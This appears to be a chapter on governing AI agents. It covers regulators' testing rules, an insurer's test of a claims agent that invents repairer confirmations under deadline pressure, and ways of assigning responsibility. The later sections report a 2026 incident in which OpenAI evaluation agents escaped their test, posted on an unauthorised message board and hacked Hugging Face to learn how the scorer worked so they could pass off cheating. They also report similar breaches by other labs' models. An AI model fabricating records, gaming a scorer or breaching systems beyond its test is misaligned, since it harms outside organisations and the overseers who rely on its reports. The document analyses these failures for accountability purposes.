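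Steptoe reports that, under the OCC's framework, a single validation may not be enough when updates, prompts or a vendor's changes can alter a system's behaviour. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. The framework creates no new duties for banks, so it does not require these assessments.

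US federal agencies have firmer rules. Memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use and complete a written impact assessment that includes an independent review. An agency that can't see a supplier's code or data still has to test the system, for example by querying it and examining its answers. The memo gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using systems that didn't. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, so the agency that wants to use a system can exempt itself from part of the testing.

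The EU AI Act asks less of deployers before first use. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it presents a serious risk;
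- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

The article has no general requirement for deployers to test a system's behaviour before using it. But Article 27 requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that evaluate creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, to assess the system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights. They can complete that assessment in writing without testing the system.

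Article 25 of the Act covers some drift. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. Deployers' duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act now start on December 2, 2027. Household claims are not among those uses, so the insurer would be following these rules voluntarily.

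### New York's hiring audits

A deployer that does its own testing also has something to gain from a good result. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, leaves much to the deployer. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must commission a yearly independent audit for bias by race and sex, publish a summary, and notify candidates.

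The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides for itself whether its use of the tool meets this definition. If it decides that its managers give the tool even slightly less weight than the definition requires, it doesn't need an audit and doesn't have to tell anyone why.

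Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6 per cent) and the required notices from 13 (3.3 per cent). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs was out of scope. An outsider can't tell these cases from violations, and the researchers call this situation "null compliance".

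Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for acceptable differences between groups. The tools may have been fair, but the public might also never have seen the bad audits, because an employer that received one could have stopped using the tool or reconsidered whether the law applied.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city could therefore have found more problems under the existing law by checking more carefully.

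The law also limited what the audits had to measure. At the National Academies workshop, Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology recalled that when advocates asked why the law left out discrimination against disabled people, they were told it would be too hard to measure. A company that designs its own tests may be just as tempted to leave out what is hard to measure.

The insurer's head of claims should therefore not decide whether the agent needs a test or whether a change voids its approval. The risk staff could keep a register of every AI tool and record the reason whenever someone decides that a tool doesn't need testing. An internal auditor could then review a random sample of those reasons. This is much cheaper than testing every tool, and it would expose a department that had avoided the rule by defining its tools as exempt.

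### When the deployer lacks the skill or access

Most organisations don't employ anyone who has tested an AI agent, and hiring help is difficult too. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", and that online profiles reveal little about whether someone has done such work. At the National Academies workshop, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University called cost a significant barrier. A small insurer could reasonably object to repeating work that a company worth billions has already done.

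The local test requires less skill than it seems to. The insurer can run it without knowing how the developer trained the model. The insurer needs people who know the work and can notice when something looks wrong, and it already employs them. The harder tasks are building a safe copy of the claims system, choosing a fair sample and calculating the uncertainty.

Companies in the same sector could share those tasks. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study are a good example. They followed a common method, each analysed its own patients, and they compared results without sharing patient data. A laboratory funded by several insurers could write the scenarios, supply the scoring software and train staff. Each insurer would still have to run the scenarios on its own configuration, because a single result from the laboratory's standard claims system would have the same weakness as a single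 hospital's sepsis study.

Contracts can fill some of the gaps in access. Polsinelli recommends that banks get notice of material changes, a right to audit, and the supplier's cooperation in investigating incidents. In *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown suggests defining what an agent may do in testable terms, including exactly when it must stop and ask a person. The firm also suggests requiring formal approval before anyone expands the agent's access. These are the firms' recommendations, not legal requirements.

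For the claims agent, a useful contract would entitle the insurer to:

- the number of runs and failures in the developer's relevant tests, for each model version;
- notice before the supplier replaces the model, and continued use of the old version while the insurer tests the new one;
- permission to test the agent under pressure;
- a report of every known action outside the agent's authority, however small the loss.

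On the last point, Mayer Brown suggests a compromise in which the supplier reports every out-of-scope action but compensates the customer only for material ones. That would suit the insurer, since one false note may cost little but can be the first sign of a pattern. However, as Soder and Oueslati pointed out, small customers often can't negotiate contract terms with a dominant AI supplier. Insurers buying together might do better.

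A deployer can also combine an outside audit of the model with a small test of its own. The audit can check things that the deployer can't see, such as whether the developer trained the model on the test scenarios. The local test checks whether the audit's result holds in the deployer's system. But a small test can't rule out a low failure rate. If the insurer saw no failures in 100 runs, it could rule out a rate above about 3 per cent, which would still allow up to about 60 false notes in 2,000 late claims. With no failures in 300 runs, the limit would be about 20.

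If the insurer can't manage even that many runs, it can give the agent less power. The agent could read documents and draft notes while a person closes each claim. Banks may restrict a model in a similar way when they have to use it before finishing validation. The person closing the claim would still have to check the repairer's actual reply, because the agent's note could be false.

### The insurer's own test

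To run the test, the insurer's software team builds a copy of the claims system and installs the agent with the model version, instructions, tools and permissions it will have in use. The risk staff randomly choose 400 of the previous year's claims that reached the last afternoon of the month without a confirmation. They run each claim once, with the department one short of its target and the repairer not responding. Before starting, they define a failure as any note recording a confirmation that never arrived, even if the software then stops the agent from closing the claim.

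The agent writes a false note in 24 of the 400 runs, or 6.0 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 8.8 per cent.

| Test | Conditions | Failures | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | General office work | 3 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.06 to 0.87% |
| Outside evaluator | Harder simulations with a deadline and no confirmation | 18 in 600 | 3.0% | 1.8 to 4.7% |
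| Insurer | Its own late claims, in the final configuration | 24 in 400 | 6.0% | 3.9 to 8.8% |

The agent probably fails more often in the insurer's system than the model did in the evaluator's simulations. The insurer's interval overlaps slightly with the evaluator's, but if the two rates were the same, a gap this large would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

The insurer can't tell why from this test alone. The rule may have less effect because it sits in the procedures manual, or real claim files may be more confusing than invented ones. To find out, the insurer could rerun the same 400 claims, changing one thing at a time. Removing the deadline would show how much of the problem comes from pressure, and putting the rule in the agent's main instructions would show whether its position matters.

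The insurer should base its decision about late claims on the 6.0 per cent figure, because it comes from the only test that used the insurer's own configuration and a random sample of those claims. Averaging it with the other two results would make the estimate less relevant. The earlier reports were also useful. The evaluator had already warned the insurer in its report to test late claims, and the developer's report is still the only evidence about the 18,000 claims that don't run late.

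At 6.0 per cent, 2,000 late claims would produce about 120 false notes a year, twice as many as at the evaluator's rate, with an interval of about 78 to 176. If each costs £2,000 to correct, as in the earlier example, the expected cost is £240,000 a year. A cautious head of claims would also ask whether the department could tolerate 176 false notes, since the test doesn't rule that out. At the developer's rate, the other claims would add about 54 false notes a year, but the insurer should test a sample of those claims too before relying on that figure.

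The insurer could reject the agent, or it could change the software so that the agent can't record a confirmation unless the system holds a message from the repairer. The changed software would be a new configuration, so the earlier results, including the 24 failures, would no longer apply, and the risk staff would have to run the test again. If they found no failures in 400 new runs, they could rule out a failure rate above about 0.75 per cent, or roughly 15 false notes in a year's late claims. The head of claims would then have to decide whether as many as 15 would be acceptable.

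## Who answers when an approved system fails

Suppose the insurer makes the agent wait for a repairer's message before recording a confirmation, and the risk staff find no false notes in the new test. The head of claims approves the agent based on their report, accepting the risk of up to about 15 false notes a year.

A year later, an internal auditor telephones the repairers and finds 30 false confirmations. In about 500 of the year's 2,000 late claims, the repairer's mailbox had sent an automatic out-of-office reply. The software counted the reply as a message, and in 6 per cent of those claims the agent then recorded a confirmation. One claimant, whose repair cost £3,100, received £1,900. The copy of the claims system used for the test could not send email, so it received no automatic replies. One engineer had pointed this out, but the risk manager cut the warning to keep the report to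 two pages.

The head of claims is the easiest person to identify because she signed the approval. Whether she should answer for the false notes depends on which kind of responsibility people mean.

### Kinds of responsibility

*Causal responsibility* belongs to everyone who contributed to the outcome. The developer trained a model that sometimes invents confirmations, the engineers wrote a check that an automatic reply could satisfy, the risk manager cut the warning, and the head of claims approved the agent. A repairer who went on holiday also contributed, but nobody would blame him for it.

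*Role responsibility* is a duty that comes with a job. The risk staff had a duty to report how the test copy differed from the live system. The head of claims had a duty to read the report carefully and refuse approval if it was inadequate, but she had no duty to inspect the mail server.

The person who accepted the report is accountable even if she did nothing wrong. The board can properly ask why she accepted it, and a good explanation may be enough.

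*Blame* requires fault. She deserves some blame if she knew about the engineer's warning or would have learned of it by asking an obvious question. If she asked whether the test copy differed from the live system and the risk manager said it did not, he deserves most of the blame.

*Legal liability* is an obligation to pay or to accept a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it on a party that is not to blame. The insurer probably owes the claimant the missing £1,200 whoever was at fault, because the claimant's policy is with the insurer.

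### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article on public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by asking whether they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them, though ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person could have known or prevented, and blaming the whole organisation, because that hides the individuals who made a difference.

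The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added three more obstacles to accountability: people treat software bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. The insurer could easily face all three. Its staff might say that language models always make some mistakes, or that "the agent made it up", and the supplier's contract might exclude losses of this kind.

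Thompson's method works fairly well on the insurer's case. The engineer gave a correct warning and had no power to do more. The risk manager knew about the problem and left it out, so he has the weakest excuse. The head of claims can plead ignorance if she asked reasonable questions. But the insurer can reach these conclusions only because somebody kept the engineer's message. Without it, the insurer couldn't tell whether the manager had suppressed a warning or never received one.

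### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the operators in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

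A claims supervisor who spot-checks the agent's files and passes the false notes fits this description better than the head of claims. Cockburn (2026), a manager at the company Synoptix, argues in *Accountability Is A Design Property* that oversight is meaningless when people lack the time, training, authority or visibility to exercise it. Cockburn would ask whether the person could competently and reliably have changed the outcome. The supervisor could not have done so without telephoning the repairer.

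The head of claims is harder to judge. She could have refused the agent, but she had no control over the evidence she was given. If the insurer dismisses her and leaves the risk staff's reporting as it was, it has used her as a crumple zone. If she signed without reading the report, Elish's idea does not excuse her. Senior people can also misuse the idea by citing complexity to excuse decisions they did control.

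### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI faced these questions on a much larger scale in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would show the models' full ability. An internal research model did most of the hacking, and Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, did roughly 5 per cent.

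The agents faced a familiar pressure to solve very hard tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and the agents rarely gave up. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. In their written reasoning, the agents mostly explained the attack as a way to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass off cheating as honest work.

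People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. The dates below come from the company's technical report and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
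| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a shared internal service, and took it offline |
| July 7 | The hacking tests resumed |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems; nobody at OpenAI knew |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents |

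This is the problem of many hands in a company. A team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about it or did not grasp its importance. Their ignorance is a reasonable personal excuse only if it was not their job to make sure such reports reached them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and in August it was still reviewing how its staff had handled them.

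Accounts of the June decision differ on the on-call staff's role. According to OpenAI, they "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they "determined" this. If they only advised, either somebody else decided to continue or nobody did. It would be unfair to put most of the blame on staff who may have had no authority to stop the test and may not have known what their colleagues saw in May.

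No release procedure would have caught this failure, because OpenAI never intended to release the experimental model, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the company as having "released" it. The approvals that mattered were those to start the test and to resume it on July 7. European law has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, which the main model here never was.

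### Who investigated, and what they could examine

OpenAI investigated itself, and outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked its key findings. It also invited two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist to study the agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises, without payment, and worked with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

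The outsiders' agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between July 7 and July 13. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. So the outsiders reached no conclusion on whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped the test in June or kept it stopped in July. The only published findings on those decisions came from OpenAI.

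OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the outsiders' report, and the outsiders changed some of its emphasis and tone after the company's feedback. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they note. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the breach. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that the outsiders had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

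Some readers commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call the investigation independent. One wanted the investigators to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. The criticism is fair about the human decisions, which the investigators had no mandate to examine. It is less fair about the agents, because the investigators had the transcripts and used them to correct a common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

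Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge how much they contributed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. METR mainly asks about a model's motives and how its training produced them. To assign responsibility, an investigator would also have to ask who saw each warning and who could have stopped the test.

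### What California alleges

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended. Both could be true, since a company can fail to foresee an outcome it didn't intend but should have expected.

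The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports a further allegation that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. OpenAI reported the incidents to the state, and not all of them were successful attacks. In another alleged incident, on September 20, OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this is true, OpenAI's monitoring had improved since July, but its ability to stop a run had not improved as much.

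California and OpenAI disagree about who noticed the July breach. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own security alert on July 19 led to the discovery, and that it told Hugging Face the next day. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the company's reply that California has singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

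California is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, a legal claim about harm to the community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named companies, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, but the orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

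California deals with the problem of many hands by naming two organisations in its suit and blaming an "internal culture", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit also leaves room to add up to 100 defendants later. Florida took a different approach in June 2026, in a separate suit over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT. Its Attorney General wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for what the state calls reckless and wilful conduct. Suing only the company avoids making a scapegoat of one employee, but it may leave the people who took the decisions with little to fear. To hold an executive personally liable, however, the state must show what he himself did or knew.

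Other companies also contributed to the breach. Hugging Face's software had unknown flaws, and users of several services had left their login details exposed online. A Georgetown researcher quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* said of one such case that "the front door was left open". Those users' carelessness doesn't excuse OpenAI for failing to keep its agents inside the test.

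### When the test itself causes the harm

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes Anthropic's breaches to misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, which the company disclosed on July 30. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

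Developers often buy such tests from specialists, so one supplier's mistake can affect several developers at once. ITPro names one testing firm, Irregular, as the source of the misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that several incident statements mention the firm. Public testers can make similar mistakes, as the UK's AISI did in its own cyber exercise.

If an outside provider sets up the test, it is responsible for keeping the agents away from real networks. The developer chooses the provider, supplies the model and decides which safeguards to switch off, so it is responsible for checking the provider's settings and watching the run. If a setting is wrong, the provider may be at fault, but the developer still has to explain why nobody noticed. Three organisations that never agreed to take part shouldn't have to work out which company made the mistake.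 The developer could compensate them and then recover the money under its contract with the provider.

The insurer's test had the opposite weakness. Its engineers disabled email, which spared real repairers 400 messages about invented deadlines but also removed the automatic replies that caused the failure. They should have kept email disabled and simulated the replies inside the copy.

### How the law may reach the deployer, developer and certifier

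A customer will usually turn first to the company they dealt with. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the man C$650.88 in damages.

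The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and the insurer's agent wrote its false notes in an internal file rather than sending them to the claimant. Even so, the insurer would be unwise to argue that the agent acted on its own. The claimant also has a simpler claim, because the policy entitles him to the correct sum regardless of how the insurer got it wrong.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024) makes it easier to sue a developer. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Claimants sue under the national law, so they need to check whether their country has passed that law and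 which options it chose. For example, each country may decide whether manufacturers can argue in their defense that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

The directive would not help the claimant who is £1,200 short, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If the insurer operated in the EU and a false note led to an injury, the insurer might be one of the defendants, because the directive also treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. The developer could then be liable as the maker of a defective component. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses, so a company with no test records may be worse off than one with imperfect records.

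Certifiers are harder to hold liable. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel and hid this from inspectors. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved the manufacturer's quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its role.

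The Court left compensation to national law, and national courts disagreed. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. An AI certifier that only reviews a developer's procedures might likewise escape liability if the developer hides its bad runs. Its defence would be much weaker if an engineer had warned it about them in writing.

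### Should a certificate protect its holder?

Some certification proposals would protect a certified company from lawsuits. The case for this is that, without some legal benefit, a careful company may be worse off than one that never tests. A company that volunteers for certification pays fees, opens its records and creates test results that a claimant's lawyer may later use against it. Courts also see only the cases that went wrong, and with hindsight may treat a failure as careless even if the agreed standard allowed for some failures.

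One argument against letting a certificate shield its holder from liability is that it describes a system at one time, and the holder may learn of a fault or change the system afterwards. Another is that a shield makes the injured person bear the loss from a certifier's mistake, although under most current proposals the defendant, not the injured person, chooses the certifier.

How well a certificate protects its holder depends on the legal effect it is given. Under *immunity*, a claim fails even if the claimant can prove that the holder knew about the fault. Under a *rebuttable presumption*, the court assumes that the holder took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise. If the certificate is *mere evidence*, the court weighs it with the other evidence.

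Suppose a certified developer could prevent £120,000 a year in losses to other people by spending £50,000 on a fix. If it has to pay for all the losses, the fix saves it money. With immunity it pays for none of them, so it has no legal reason to act. With a rebuttable presumption, whether the fix saves it money depends on how often claimants can prove carelessness. If they recover half of the losses, the developer expects to pay £60,000 and should still make the fix. If they recover only a third, it expects to pay £40,000 and saves money by doing nothing. A presumption therefore needs a rule that gives claimants access to the developer's test records, or it may work much like immunity.

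Where certification is compulsory, it needs no reward, and a certificate should count only as evidence. Where it is voluntary, a rebuttable presumption seems a fair reward if it covers only the configuration the certifier examined and ends when the holder learns of a serious fault and fails to act. Immunity is hard to justify in either case. If legislators grant it, they should at least make the certifier liable, because otherwise an injured person may have nobody to sue.

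### The insurer's sign-off record

The insurer's first approval consisted of a two-page report and a signature. Before approving the agent again, the engineers change the software so that an automatic reply no longer counts as a message, and simulate such replies in the test copy. The risk staff run 1,000 late claims and find 2 false notes. The new record might look like this:

| Entry | What the insurer records | Failure it prevents |
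|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will write no more than 15 false confirmations in a year's 2,000 late claims | People read "tested" as "safe for everything" |
| Measurer | Risk staff ran the test; the software team built the copy and signed a list of its differences from the live system | Nobody takes responsibility for an unrealistic test |
| Configuration | Model version, instructions, tools, permissions and month-end target | The approval spreads to a system that nobody tested |
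| Result and uncertainty | 2 in 1,000, or 0.2% (95% interval 0.02 to 0.72%); about 4 false notes a year, possibly 14 | The approver mistakes a low count for a guarantee |
| Dissent | An engineer believes that forwarded emails may also unlock the field; the test did not cover this | A manager edits out a warning |
| Approver | The head of claims, who can refuse; the board separately approves the target | Nobody decides, or one signature covers other people's decisions |
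| Conditions | Staff telephone the repairer in 50 random late claims a month; a person handles any claim with a forwarded email | A fault continues unseen, or a known doubt goes unaddressed |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or at any change that voids the test | An old approval outlives the system it described |
| Withdrawal | The head of claims, the head of risk or the duty manager, each acting alone | Staff notice a fault but can only advise |

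With the monthly telephone calls, the insurer would probably have found the fault by spring of the first year, when it had affected only a few claimants. With 30 false notes in 2,000 late claims, a random check of 50 claims has about a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one. After three months of checks, the chance is about 90 per cent.

To protect the dissent entry, the engineer should write it personally, and the risk manager should be able to reply to it but not delete it. The head of claims can still approve the agent over an objection if she gives her reason. If forwarded emails do unlock the field, the insurer will know she had read the warning and what she did about it.

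A duty manager who can withdraw approval will sometimes do so when nothing is wrong. Staff can process late claims by hand for a day, so a mistaken stop does the insurer little harm. A hospital that relied on an AI system for urgent care would need a different rule, because stopping the system could harm patients.

### When the approver becomes a scapegoat

A sign-off record can also make it easier to blame the wrong person, since it puts a name beside the decision. The risk is greatest when the approver cannot really refuse, perhaps because the board has already announced the launch or there is no money for another test. An insurer might also have a junior manager sign because it is willing to lose that person. A simple check is whether the company would have stopped the launch if the approver had said no.

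The approver also needs the full results, access to the people who produced them, and enough time to question both. Everyone else who made a relevant decision should sign for it. In the insurer's case, the risk manager would answer for the report, the software team for the test copy and the board for the target. The head of claims would answer only for accepting the remaining risk, because that was the only part she decided.

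A head of claims who asked the right questions and received false answers should explain what happened and keep her job. If the insurer punishes her anyway, her successor may refuse to approve any AI agent, or avoid asking questions whose answers could later count against them.
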